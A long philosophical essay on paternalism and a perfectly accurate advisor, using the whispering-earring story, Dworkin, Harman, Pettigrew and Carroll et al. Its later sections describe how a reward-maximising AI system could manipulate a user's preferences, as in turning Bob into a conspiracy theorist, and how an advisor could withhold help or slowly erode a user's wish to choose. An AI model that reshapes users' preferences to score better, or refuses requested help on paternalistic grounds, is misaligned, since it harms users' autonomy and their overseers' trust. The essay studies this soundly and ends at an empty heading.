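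Patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. An advisor who knew this could influence a patient's decision by choosing which figure to give. By the suggested test, it would be interfering with a patient who would reconsider if she found out, but not with one who would go ahead anyway. Disclosing an influence need not weaken it. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default option had just as much effect on people who had learned that someone chose it because defaults usually influence decisions.

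The stipulations about the perfectly accurate advisor rule out manipulation, so it would not choose its sentences this way, but they allow the earring's last stage, when the wearer can hardly refuse. Most of the accounts of autonomy imply that the clicks interfere with her autonomy. If they do, and the earring makes them for her good, whether it treats her paternalistically depends on whether she consented. She agreed to listen to advice when she kept the earring on, but nobody had told her about the clicks.

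Finally, the brother might say nothing, hoping that she will learn from the decision. Dworkin allows that omissions can be paternalistic, and he counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference. A doctor owes a patient her diagnosis, while a stranger who overhears the woman on a train owes her nothing. A brother is somewhere in between, and probably closer to the doctor once she has asked him. Dworkin admits that the concept of paternalism is not purely descriptive if we must settle a question about rights before we can apply it.

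### Substituting one's judgement for hers

Seana Shiffrin's 2000 account puts less weight on liberty. She thinks the central feature of paternalism is that one person substitutes his own judgement or agency for another's, and she doubts that he has to be acting for the other person's good. On her view, a man who takes over his colleague's half of a talk because he thinks she will botch it may be acting paternalistically even if he does it only for the audience's sake.

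*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) develops this approach by describing a paternalist as someone who thinks himself the better judge and tries to cut the usual connection between what the other person thinks and what she does. Advice ordinarily leaves that connection alone, since the brother's opinion is one more thing for his sister to consider, and she decides what to make of it. Cholbi therefore thinks that reasoning with people is not paternalistic, and neither is anything they have consented to. But he would call it paternalistic if the brother offered her money to stay because he thought she was incapable of seeing what is good for her. The offer would take away none of her options, but the money would be a reason unconnected with any she already had.

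Cholbi argues that respecting someone as a rational agent means deferring to her even when she uses her rational powers less than competently. If so, a perfectly accurate advisor's better judgment makes its advice worth hearing but does not entitle it to decide for her. He also holds that interfering with how a person pursues her ends is generally less objectionable than interfering with the ends themselves. An earring that overrode its wearer to get her what she already wanted would therefore generally be less objectionable than one that overrode her ends.

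Cholbi's account is stricter than Dworkin's about silence. If a brother keeps quiet for his sister's benefit, he has compared what she would do if he spoke with what she will do if he doesn't, and chosen the one he thinks better for her. Cholbi sees no basis for treating this differently from steering her by something he says, even though silence seems to leave her thinking undisturbed. The brother therefore acts paternalistically whether or not he owes her his opinion. This seems right when he is managing her, though it implies that family life contains a great deal of paternalism.

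### When offering reasons is paternalistic

Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that even offering someone reasons can be paternalistic if it is motivated by distrust of her agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on matters that are hers to deal with. Suppose the woman has set aside a weekend to think about the two jobs, and on Friday evening her brother sends her eleven pages of excellent argument, all of it true. She may still be annoyed, because he evidently assumed that she would miss these points and because he has left her little to work out for herself.

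Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, treats insult and intrusion as separate objections that often occur together. He thinks the insult matters most between individuals. Few people take it personally when a government official remarks that people should save more money, but they are more likely to when their in-laws tell them to. The earring is open to the objection about insult because it advises only its wearer, and it speaks because it has a better idea than hers, which implies a criticism of her own. Her decision to keep it on answers the objection about intrusion for as long as she wants it there, but the advice is still insulting.

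Tsai also thinks closeness can make paternalism less objectionable. Friends and spouses share a history, know each other well, and are vulnerable to each other. The earring knows its wearer better than any friend could, but she knows almost nothing about it, and it risks nothing by being wrong about her.

Enoch's account gives an advisor a reason to explain its advice. But by Tsai's standard, a full explanation that the advisee did not ask for can be worse than just saying "stay here", because it can take over more of her thinking. An advisor could satisfy both philosophers by explaining its advice only when she asks.

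Harter (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that offering reasons can be wrong but disagrees about why. As Harter understands him, Tsai thinks it is wrong because it undermines the value of the person's life, whereas Harter thinks it is wrong because it is against her will. If the woman is delighted with her brother's eleven pages, Harter has no objection left, but Tsai can still object to the distrust that made him write them.

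Harter's view seems better for an advisor that is always right. The woman can resent her brother for underestimating her, but such an advisor does not underestimate anyone. True remarks can still be insulting, but her strongest complaint against the advisor would be that it spoke after she had asked it to be quiet.

Withholding advice can also be condescending. Galley (2026) holds in *The Ethics of Persuasion* that trying to persuade people is an essential way of recognising that they are rational. He is writing about moral disagreement, but a brother who never argued with his sister for fear of seeming condescending would also be treating her as if there were no use reasoning with her.

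### "As judged by themselves"

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, proposed steering people towards choices that make them "better off, as judged by themselves". The perfectly accurate advisor uses the same standard, so help on those terms might seem unobjectionable.

Grill's *Respect for what?* describes the economist Robert Sugden's objection to Thaler and Sunstein. Psychologists have found that what people prefer often depends on things that seem irrelevant, such as the order in which they see the options. Thaler and Sunstein infer that people need help to get what they prefer. Sugden finds this inference strange, because if preferences vary with the setting, it is unclear which of them the helper should serve. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake comes first in the line and fruit when the fruit does. A manager who puts the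 fruit first and says that the customer really wants fruit needs a reason to treat the choice of fruit as the customer's own judgement and the choice of cake as a mistake. Thaler and Sunstein sometimes describe mistakes as decisions people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Grill finds it unclear whether Thaler and Sunstein mean to serve the preferences people have or the ones people would have under those conditions.

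The objection affects the perfectly accurate advisor too. "Better by her own preferences" assumes that she has preferences that stay put while the advisor consults them. For cake and fruit she may not, and then the advisor has nothing true to say. But the woman's attachment to her sister does not depend on the order in which someone lists the jobs. Sugden's point therefore narrows the range of questions on which such an advisor could be right, and probably removes a good many small ones, without showing that it could never be right at all. (If its advice changes what she prefers, there is a further difficulty about which preferences should count.)

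Sugden proposes respecting people's choices, whether or not any coherent preference lies behind them. He thinks most people identify more naturally with the self that buys and sells than with the self that makes plans. Grill replies that a self that identifies with its choices is already reflective, and that, knowing how many of those choices rest on mistakes, it has no reason to favour them over its preferences. This last step is doubtful, because someone can know that she makes mistakes and still want other people to let her make them.

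### What the advisor has to respect

Grill thinks we owe respect to both choices and preferences. Suppose you pick one of two identical hummus wraps, without caring which, and a colleague swaps the one on your tray for the other. This frustrates no preference of yours, but Grill thinks it is disrespectful because you had chosen. Or suppose you are taking a guest hiking and have two spare jackets to lend, a windproof one and a fashionable one. She always prefers fashionable jackets, even on hikes, but she regards the decision as yours. Grill thinks you have some reason to lend her the fashionable jacket, even though it will do her no good.

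Advice that the advisee can refuse satisfies both demands, because it serves her preferences and leaves the choice to her. Whether the advisor should speak at all is more like the question of the jackets. The advisee does not choose what the advisor says, but she may have a preference about it. If Grill is right, this preference is a reason for the advisor to speak if she wants to hear and to keep quiet if she doesn't, independently of what is best for her.

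Grill gives extra weight to what he calls *true preferences*, the ones that remain after we remove conflicts among a person's preferences while giving up as little as possible. Suppose the woman wants an accurate answer to every question and also wants to remain a good judge, but cannot have both because judgement needs practice. If, measured by what she would sacrifice for each, the wish for answers has a strength of 7 and the wish to stay a good judge has a strength of 5, only the wish for answers is a true preference. With the numbers reversed, she would have a true preference for deciding some things unaided. Because the procedure only removes preferences, it cannot give the indifferent sister a wish to be competent.

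In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Nir Ben-Moshe (2023) asks where the paternalist gets the standard for judging someone mistaken, and contrasts two patients. One is a Jehovah's Witness who has refused blood for religious reasons. His doctor gives it to him anyway because society thinks such beliefs are mistaken. The other, Mr R., is paralysed from the neck down after falling from a horse, and a few days later he asks the hospital to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death over life, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse the request because Mr R. is not thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by.

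Both interventions are paternalistic, since Mr R. is competent to decide and has decided. The doctor's paternalism is *external* because his standard comes from outside the Witness's values, while the intern's is *internal* because hers comes from Mr R.'s own values. Ben-Moshe points out that, in Shiffrin's terms, an external paternalist replaces the patient's judgement with his own or other people's, and an internal one replaces it with the judgement the patient would make in better conditions.

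Someone who does not want a treatment may not be consoled to hear that a truer version of himself would have wanted it. Ben-Moshe answers that internal paternalism is easiest to justify if the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it through. This condition also limits internal paternalism, because if Mr R. still prefers to die after long discussion, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values.

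An advisor that served only the advisee's own values could not be an external paternalist. If it only advised her, it would not be a paternalist at all on Ben-Moshe's definition, which, like Dworkin's, requires interference. If it cancelled her acceptance of the distant job because she would be lonely there, it would be an internal paternalist. It would have less excuse than the intern, because it could persuade her and would not need to act without her knowledge.

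### Keeping good advice from people

Now suppose that the advisor rations its answers for Mill's reasons. When the woman asks which job to take, it says it has no opinion. This is a lie, and lies told for someone's benefit are among Dworkin's standard examples of paternalism. The advisor could instead admit that it knows but say it would rather she worked the answer out herself. Then it deceives nobody, and she can ask someone else. Tsai describes a friend who, worried about your health, refuses to drive you to the shop for cigarettes. The friend's motive is paternalistic and the refusal may limit your options, though you could ask someone else for a lift. If there is only one advisor that is always right, its refusal limits the woman's options much more, because nobody else can give her an equally reliable answer.

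Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. A friend who won't drive you because she is tired is not being paternalistic. If an advisor withheld advice because the woman's children will need a mother with some judgement of her own, it would not be acting only for her good, and so would not meet Dworkin's third condition. An advisor that withheld advice so that the woman herself would reason better would be practising what Bondy (2024) calls epistemic paternalism, roughly interfering in people's inquiries for their own epistemic benefit.

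The person being advised can also remove the paternalism by agreeing beforehand that advice may be withheld. If a student tells his tutor never to give him the answers, a tutor who later refuses him one is only keeping to their agreement. If the student then sincerely says he has changed his mind, the tutor's position becomes more like the intern's.

Ben-Moshe's distinction separates the two sisters who wear earrings. The one who always wanted to run her own life cares about judging well, so an advisor that withheld an answer for the sake of her judgement would be an internal paternalist, and might even be giving her what she most wants. The other sister has never cared about judging well. Someone who withheld advice to protect her competence would be imposing a value she does not hold, much as the doctor did to the Witness. This is awkward for people who think relying on the earring harms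 her, because they can protect her only by external paternalism. They can still tell her what they think, and if she listens and carries on, they have treated her no worse than the earring does.

### Whether soft paternalism can justify the vault

The city in Alexander's story goes further and locks the earring away from people who would gladly wear it. If it does this for their good, it seems paternalistic. One could object that the earring is the city's to keep and that nobody has a right to wear it. Dworkin has a similar difficulty with a father who distrusts one child's handling of money and so leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty he has lost. Cholbi's account handles such cases more easily, because both the father and a city that refuses every willing wearer evidently think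 their own judgement should replace the other person's.

A soft paternalist who defended the vault would have to argue that willing wearers do not really know what they are choosing. Mill's example is a man about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Someone may seize him, because he does not want to fall into the river. But Mill added that when harm is possible but not certain, a competent person should be warned and then left to decide.

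So it matters whether a new wearer has been properly warned. The earring does warn her, but only once and without giving a reason. A sign at the bridge reading "Better for you if you turn back" would leave the man unsure whether the planks were rotten or the view was better from the other side. A new wearer also does not know yet that the earring is always right, so she cannot rely on its record in place of an explanation. If she ignores the warning, she does so knowing almost nothing about what will happen to her brain. A soft paternalist may therefore stop her at the door of the vault.

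But he may not keep her there for long. The priests know about the wasted brains, and the Book of Dark Waves contains the histories of the wearers. Once someone has shown her all this and given her time to think, soft paternalism requires the city to respect her decision. It could justify making her wait and look at the anatomical drawings, even if she finds them unpleasant, but not keeping the vault closed permanently. If Kadmi learned anything important from his two hours of questions, the city should tell her that too. If it hid what he learned and then refused her because she was badly informed, it would be responsible for her ignorance.

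A person can understand exactly what the earring does and still want it, even though a rich and much-loved life in exchange for most of one's neocortex is a strange thing to want. The city might reply that anyone who still wants the earring must have misunderstood the bargain. Davies observes in *Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* that people who interfere may often be acting on a hunch like this one, that the person cannot really be competent or cannot really know. If the city relied on such hunches freely, it could treat any disagreement about values as ignorance, and soft paternalism would then permit everything that hard paternalism does.

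A better argument for the vault appeals to the wearer's future autonomy. Dworkin mentions the view that one may restrict a person's autonomy now to preserve more of it later, as when the law keeps mind-destroying drugs from people who want them. Mill similarly argued that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery. This is a good reason to prevent the last stage of reliance, when the wearer probably cannot take the earring off, but a poor reason to stop her from asking about careers. A city that accepted this argument could lend the earring out for a week at a time and examine borrowers when they returned it, instead of keeping it in the vault.

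*The Duty Against Paternalism* defends freedom, rather than autonomy, as the liberal ideal, and holds that only consent justifies intervening in someone's life, but that the consent may come afterwards. This could also justify interference here, since a woman who was kept from the earring might thank the city ten years later. But she would probably also have thanked the city for giving her the earring, since wearers do not regret following its advice. If both policies would produce gratitude, later gratitude is no reason to prefer one over the other.

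### Reliance a person would endorse

Anthropic's 2026 constitution describes how the company wants its Claude AI models to behave. Under its standard, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it herself. The constitution makes an exception for people who have said they want to improve their own abilities, and for other cases where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is not in the person's interest.

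This standard avoids the most obvious forms of paternalism, both in giving help and in withholding it. An advisor following it would not press help on a student who wants to learn, or make a busy programmer sit through a tutorial to improve her character. In Ben-Moshe's terms, the standard is internal, because it depends on the person's own values as she would see them after some thought.

But what she would endorse on reflection may not be what she is asking for now. If the advisor refuses her the code because she would, on reflection, rather learn, it is doing to her on a small scale what the intern wants to do to Mr R. The advisor can usually avoid this easily by asking whether she wants the answer or help in finding it, since her reply counts as consent. It has to guess what she would want on reflection mainly when asking would be a nuisance, or when she has never thought about how much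 she relies on it and each request seems harmless. Even then, it can raise the matter once and go by what she says.

The exception about a person's interest is harder to classify. If "interest" means what she would care about on reflection, the exception adds little. If it means what is good or bad for her whatever she thinks of it, an advisor who acts on it could be an external paternalist. The indifferent sister has thought about the earring and is content to rely on it, so her reliance passes the test of reflection. Only the second meaning of "interest" would give an advisor a reason to withhold advice from her.

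## Whose preferences count when advice changes them

An advisor that relies on someone's preferences has to rely on those she has at some particular time. The choice of time doesn't matter for advice about breakfast, because what she eats won't change her other preferences. But careers, marriages and wars change what people care about. "Better by her own lights" can then mean better by the preferences she has before she follows the advice, those she has afterwards, those she has throughout her life, or those she would have on informed reflection.

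Suppose a woman rates a life as a painter at 10 and a life as a dentist at 6, on a scale with no top. If she became a painter, these ratings would stay the same. If she became a dentist, she would grow to love the precision of the work and come to see painting as self-indulgent.

| Who is rating | Life as a painter | Life as a dentist |
|---|---|---|
| The woman now | 10 | 6 |
| The woman after becoming a painter | 10 | 6 |
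| The woman after becoming a dentist | 4 | 9 |

Left to herself, a woman would become a painter, but her advisor tells her to become a dentist. The advice is bad by her current ratings, which give painting 10 and dentistry 6, but good by the ratings she will have after following it, which give painting 4 and dentistry 9. We could instead compare how she would rate each life while living it, which favors painting by 10 to 9. But that comparison works only if the two ratings are on the same scale, and dentistry may simply have made her easier to please.

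She will not regret her career, whichever one she takes. So an advisor that has told a hundred people to become dentists, all of whom are now content, has not shown that it gives better advice than one that has done the same with painters.

Asking what she would want if she were fully informed doesn't settle the matter either, because she would know all six numbers in the table and still have to decide which row to go by.

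Subjectivists, who think a person's reasons come from her desires, also disagree about whether her future desires give her reasons now. Derek Parfit objected that they cannot explain why a reason she will have later should carry any weight today. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was partly right, since future reasons sometimes do have authority now. He reports that some of his fellow subjectivists count only current desires as fundamental. Their view has trouble with a twenty-year-old who cares nothing about being comfortable at seventy, because she seems to have a reason to save anyway. But if she will be a snob at seventy, it is hard to believe that she should start befriending high-status people now.

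### The no-regret test

Much of the earring's reputation comes from no recorded wearer having regretted following its advice. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) gives a reason to be less impressed by this. People often reason that they should do something because they will be glad they did it. Harman describes skipping a film to work on her paper for this reason, and she thinks her reasoning was good. But a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby could reason the same way. If she has the baby, she will love him and be glad that he exists. Harman thinks the girl should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

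The girl's later gladness need not involve any mistake. She may admit that waiting would have been better for her and still reasonably prefer the past in which her son was born. But her love for him is what makes that preference reasonable, and at fourteen she does not love him yet. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable later, and foreseeable now, even if it is not reasonable to act on now.

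Harman agrees that the girl would be glad either way, since if she waits she will love the child she has at twenty-five, but thinks this does not fully explain what is wrong with the reasoning. When people expect to be glad whatever they do, they tend to conclude, mistakenly in the girl's case, that they can't go wrong. Comparing *how* glad she would be doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off, yet Mary would be more intensely glad of that child than she would ever be of having been prudent. The same doubt applies to comparing the painter's 10 with the dentist's 9.

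In another of Harman's examples, she considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. At present she likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what other people call her laziness. The army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and she would come to value these changes. Harman rejects this as an argument for enlisting, though she admits it may look like a good one. Similarly, if the earring tells a wearer "Become a soldier" and she is glad of it ten years later, she is judging by values that the army gave her.

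Harman thinks that expected gladness is good evidence when a person will be glad *because* the choice was better, but not when her gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, love for somebody, or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have been. These exceptions don't usually apply to decisions about breakfast or taxes. But the earring's wearers tend to end up with large and happy families, and their gladness about the decisions that led to those families comes largely from love.

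A preference theorist can reply that later satisfaction makes a choice good, rather than merely being evidence that it was. Harman acknowledges that a desire-satisfaction view implies this. But it is true of both the painter's satisfaction and the dentist's, so the theorist still has to say how to compare them.

All the recorded wearers who disobeyed the earring regretted it. This fits a principle Harman discusses, that someone should do something if she will be glad if she does it and will regret it if she doesn't. The girl and Mary are not counterexamples, because they would be glad either way. To refute the principle, Harman would need a case where someone does what is best in every way she should care about, yet reasonably wishes she hadn't. Harman considers torture, finds no convincing case, and leaves the question open.

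If this part of the record is accurate, no wearer can have disobeyed the earring about a choice like the one between painting and dentistry, because whichever career it recommended, a woman who chose the other would have been glad she did. But even a perfect record would not show that the earring served the preferences its wearers began with. Suppose that painting would disappoint the woman, and after some years of it she would rate painting 3 and dentistry 5. She will then be glad if she follows the advice to become a dentist and sorry if she ignores it, although she rates dentistry lower today. Most people would call that good advice. It is less clearly good if she already expects the disappointment and wants to paint anyway, because she cares more about art than about enjoying her life.

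### Sour grapes

Some changes of preference look suspicious whatever their results. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed *adaptive preferences*, which have shifted to fit the options a person has. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished such shifts from *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can get. For example, a sailor who moves inland might make himself learn to enjoy hill walking.

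Ben Colburn attributes what is wrong with adaptive preferences to *covert influence*, which occurs when a person can have a preference only if she is unaware of what truly explains it. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he admitted that he despised them because they were out of reach, whereas the sailor can tell anyone why he took up walking. Colburn thinks that covert influence undermines autonomy because the person has not decided on the preference for herself.

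If the woman became a dentist, both her ratings would change, perhaps for different reasons. Dentistry would rise from 6 to 9 after she had practised it for years, which looks like learning. Painting would fall from 10 to 4 after she had lost the chance to do it, which looks more like the fox deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour. On Colburn's account, an advisor should ask whether she would still rate painting 4 if she knew why her rating had fallen. If she wouldn't, the advisor should put painting back to 10, which makes it better than dentistry even by her corrected ratings as a dentist.

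But a preference can be free of covert influence and still be a poor guide to an earlier decision. Harman discusses deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured their deafness when they were babies. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the view that such preferences are merely adaptive, and Harman agrees that there is nothing misguided about them. They are reasonable because deafness has shaped these people's lives and characters. Harman's point is that it has not yet shaped a baby's, so the adults' gladness does not tell parents what to choose. (She also claims that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which she admits is controversial, but this particular point does not depend on it.)

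Reliance on an advisor could itself produce adaptive preferences. Someone who can no longer decide well has a motive to believe that deciding was never worth the trouble. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) predict on theoretical grounds that long reliance on AI can end in *preference inversion*, in which people experience their dependence as a preference rather than a deficit. They did not observe this effect. If they are right, a contented user's preference for relying on AI is weak evidence that reliance suits her. Preference inversion would not explain the sister who never cared who made her decisions, because she was indifferent before she put on the earring.

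### Choosing for a self one has not met

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that a person must have to learn what they are like, and that also change what she cares about. Having a first child is often such an experience. Paul argues that people cannot decide whether to have one the way they expect to, by imagining life as a parent and asking how much they would like it, because they don't know what it would be like for them. They can instead decide whether they want to find out what it is like and who they would become.

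A perfectly accurate advisor might know what the woman cannot imagine, and could tell her that she would come to rate dentistry 9. On Paul's view, this would not let her choose in the way she had hoped. She would be like a man who has never tasted anything sweet and hears from a reliable friend that he would love honey. The advisor could tell her how satisfied she would be, admit that it can't convey what that would be like, and ask whether she wants to find out.

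Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that people can choose rationally in such cases by taking a weighted average of what their different selves want. Suppose the woman's present ratings get weight *w* and her later ones get 1 − *w*, and that only the selves who would live a life rate it. Painting scores 10 whatever *w* is, because she rates it 10 now and would do so later. Dentistry scores 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 3*w*, which is at most 9, so the advisor should tell her to paint.

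If she would come to rate dentistry 12 instead of 9, its score would be 12 − 6*w*, which is more than 10 when *w* is below one third. She should then train as a dentist if she gives her future self more than two thirds of the weight, but not if she weights her present and future selves equally. Past selves can count as well. Suppose that at the age of ten she admired the family dentist and rated dentistry 10 and painting 1. With the original numbers and equal weight for the child, the present woman and the future one, painting averages 7 and dentistry about 8.3. It seems odd that a ten-year-old's ambitions should decide the matter, but averaging does not specify how much weight a child should have.

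Pettigrew's proposal did not convince Paul. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the computer scientists Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward but doubt that people can keep the weights apart from the ratings. For example, the woman's current rating of 6 for dentistry may already reflect how much she cares about being a contented dentist later. They also point out that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans.

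Weighting also lets an advisor justify a bad recommendation by making her love the result more. Even if nine tenths of the weight goes to her present ratings, dentistry scores higher than painting once her later rating for it is above 46. An advisor that could make her fanatical enough about dentistry to rate it that highly would then be right to recommend it.

Pettigrew's later work on nudging contains a better safeguard. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off "as judged by themselves" after it. Pettigrew objects that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating her into different preferences, and suggests that she should judge it beneficial both before and after. By her plain ratings, advice to switch to dentistry fails, because she would reject it now. If she were about to become a dentist to please her parents,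 advice to paint would pass, because she prefers painting now and would go on preferring it. (Pettigrew has in mind her overall judgement, which may already give some weight to what she will want later.)

### Eight standards for a system that can change its user

Engineers who build AI systems face a version of this problem, because a system that learns to satisfy people may also learn to change them. In the standard model, a fixed reward function scores each of the system's actions, and the system aims for the highest total. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects her evaluations. The system's actions can change θ, so the designer has to specify which θ to use in scoring each action. If the functions favour different behaviour, the model does not determine which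 one to use.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, leaving him alone earns 20 and exposing him earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 30 and exposing him earns 100, so the system exposes him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a single irreversible change is possible. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best she could have without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about, because the higher scores eventually outweigh any initial loss.

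They compare eight standards. The table applies each to the woman who would otherwise paint, supposing that she would come to rate dentistry 12.

| Standard | Ratings that count | Recommendation | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at each moment | Dentistry | Rewards changing her |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Dentistry | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial | Those she starts with | Painting | Ignores later changes of mind |
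| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Painting | Cannot help her preferences improve |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, if they develop as they would have anyway | Painting | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Her current ones, for the next step only | Painting | Misses long-term harm |
| Privileged | Those of one version of her, treated as correct | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version |
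| Unambiguous desirability | All those she could come to have, each with a veto | No advice to switch | Often permits only inaction |

Going by her initial ratings has odd results, although it seems the obvious way to protect against manipulation. If Bob had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever recovered. The standard can even lead a system to change someone's preferences for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. An assistant following this preference would urge him to write, and would keep urging him even after he became a poet and hated it.

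The veto standard is the safest of the eight, and it is stricter than Pettigrew's. It permits a system to act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have ranks the result at least as high as what would happen if the system did nothing. Suppose again that the woman is about to become a dentist to please her parents. She wants to paint, and if she painted she would never wish otherwise. But without advice she would become a dentist who rates painting at 4 and dentistry at 9. This possible future self vetoes the advice, so the advisor must say nothing.

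Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either restrict a system to help that is good by all of a person's preferences, and risk it doing very little, or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable, and risk getting this wrong. Their examples are deliberately simple, with known preferences and a clear idea of what would happen if the system did nothing. They argue that this strengthens the conclusion, because the problem remains even when designers know what the person wants.

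They also show that designers can't make the judgement using a formula based on ratings alone. Diana is on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she will want it to once she has exercised. The ratings in her case are exactly the same as in Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, so they must be relying on something other than the ratings, such as whether the change came about through better health or through falsehoods.

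### What an accurate advisor could go by

Advice cannot count as accurate just because it satisfies the preferences it produces, since an advisor could then be right about anything as long as it was good at changing people. Adding up a person's satisfaction over her lifetime, or averaging it with her present wishes, has a milder form of the same problem. Going only by her present wishes stops rewarding the advisor for making her easier to please, but it ignores every later change of mind, including those that come from learning something.

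Pettigrew's requirement that she approve both before and after the change works better, especially when combined with Colburn's requirement that the change not depend on her being unaware of its cause. Most advice about breakfast, taxes and the quickest way to work easily meets both requirements. For some careers and marriages, her preferences before and after will conflict, and then neither option is simply better by her own standards. An advisor can still tell her what she would come to want in each life and leave the choice to her.

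A person's approval before and after each suggestion is not enough if her preferences change slowly. Suppose the woman with the two job offers would lose 8 by giving up the choice. An accurate advisor would not steer her from the job worth 50 to the one worth 55, because she would end up at 47. Now suppose she takes its advice on five other matters, where the gains easily outweigh the 8, and each time her wish to choose for herself weakens by 1. She would then lose only 3 by giving up the choice about the job, so the same advice would leave her at 52 and would be accurate. She approved of every suggestion before and after she followed it, and the advisor can now accurately advise her on more decisions.

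Scott Alexander's earring could change its wearer's goals without ever being wrong. By the last stage its clicks serve whatever goals she has then, so it would count as accurate however far those goals had moved from the ones she started with. To rule this out, she would have to approve in advance of relying on the advisor as a whole, knowing what it would do to her wish to choose. Carroll and colleagues cannot express such approval directly in their model, because its reward functions do not score changes from one set of preferences to another, but they suggest adding such scores. A woman who has always found decisions exhausting might be glad to lose the wish to make them, but one who would be appalled at losing it could follow a long series of suggestions, each better for her when she heard it, and end up as someone she had never wanted to be.

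## Whether an advisor that is always right would warn against itself

An advisor that is always right should also be right about whether to rely on it. The earring first tells every new wearer that she would be better off without it. This is surprising because advice is information, and according to a well-known theorem, nobody should expect to do worse by getting free information before choosing. If the theorem applied to the wearer, the warning would be false. But the earring is never wrong, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for her.

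### Why free information should not hurt

The British mathematician I. J. Good proved the theorem in a 1967 note. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that he was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should go by everything she knows about the race and not just by the fact that the champion jockey is riding. Good's answer applies to people who choose by *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. He showed that making a free observation before choosing always has at least as high an expected utility as choosing straight away.

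Suppose a walker can take a ridge path or a valley path. The ridge is worth 10 to her in clear weather and 0 in fog, the valley is worth 6 either way, and clear weather and fog are equally likely. If she chooses now, she should take the valley, because the ridge averages 5. If she sees a reliable forecast first, she will take the ridge on clear days and the valley on foggy ones, for an average of 8. So the forecast is worth 2 to her. If the valley were worth 11, she would take it whatever the forecast, so the forecast would be worth nothing, but its value could never be negative.

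For the general proof, let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the probability that the observation has result *k*, multiplied by the expected value of option *j* in that case. Then

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f*(*j*, *k*).

The left side is what she can expect if she observes first, and the right side is what she can expect otherwise. For the walker, the left side is 5 + 3 = 8, and the right side is the larger of 5 + 0 and 3 + 3, which is 6. The left side can't be smaller, because observing first lets her choose the best option for each result, while otherwise she has to choose one option for all of them.

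Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a version of this in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

A new wearer doesn't yet know that the earring is reliable, but her uncertainty does not justify the warning. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to people who learn things without becoming certain of them. *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) weakens the requirement further, so that the person only has to regard the coming change in her beliefs as learning, which she would not do if she expected somebody to brainwash her.

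### What reliance can break

Skyrms also makes the assumptions of Good's proof explicit. One is that the observation changes nothing that matters to the choice. He illustrates it with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When they need it, Abbott asks if he is sure it is dry, and Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. Similarly, the wearer may learn from the advisor what is best this time but become slightly worse at working it out herself next time. Good's proof leaves out this loss because it concerns a single choice.

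The proof also assumes that she doesn't care how she comes to choose. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adapts an example about a choice between a crime novel and a biography. You prefer the novel because you like suspense. If you first read a plot summary that reveals the villain, you would rather read the biography, so you are better off choosing without the summary. A reader of the post replied that reading a novel with the ending spoiled is a different act from reading it fresh. The proof may still hold if so, but the reply also concedes that reading the summary has a downside. Someone who values working out her own decisions loses something similar whenever she hears the answer first.

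Finally, Good scores both courses by a single set of preferences. If taking advice changes what she wants, the theorem does not specify which preferences to use.

An accurate advisor has to take all these drawbacks into account, just as it had to take into account that the woman with two job offers wanted to choose for herself.

### The self-warning puzzle

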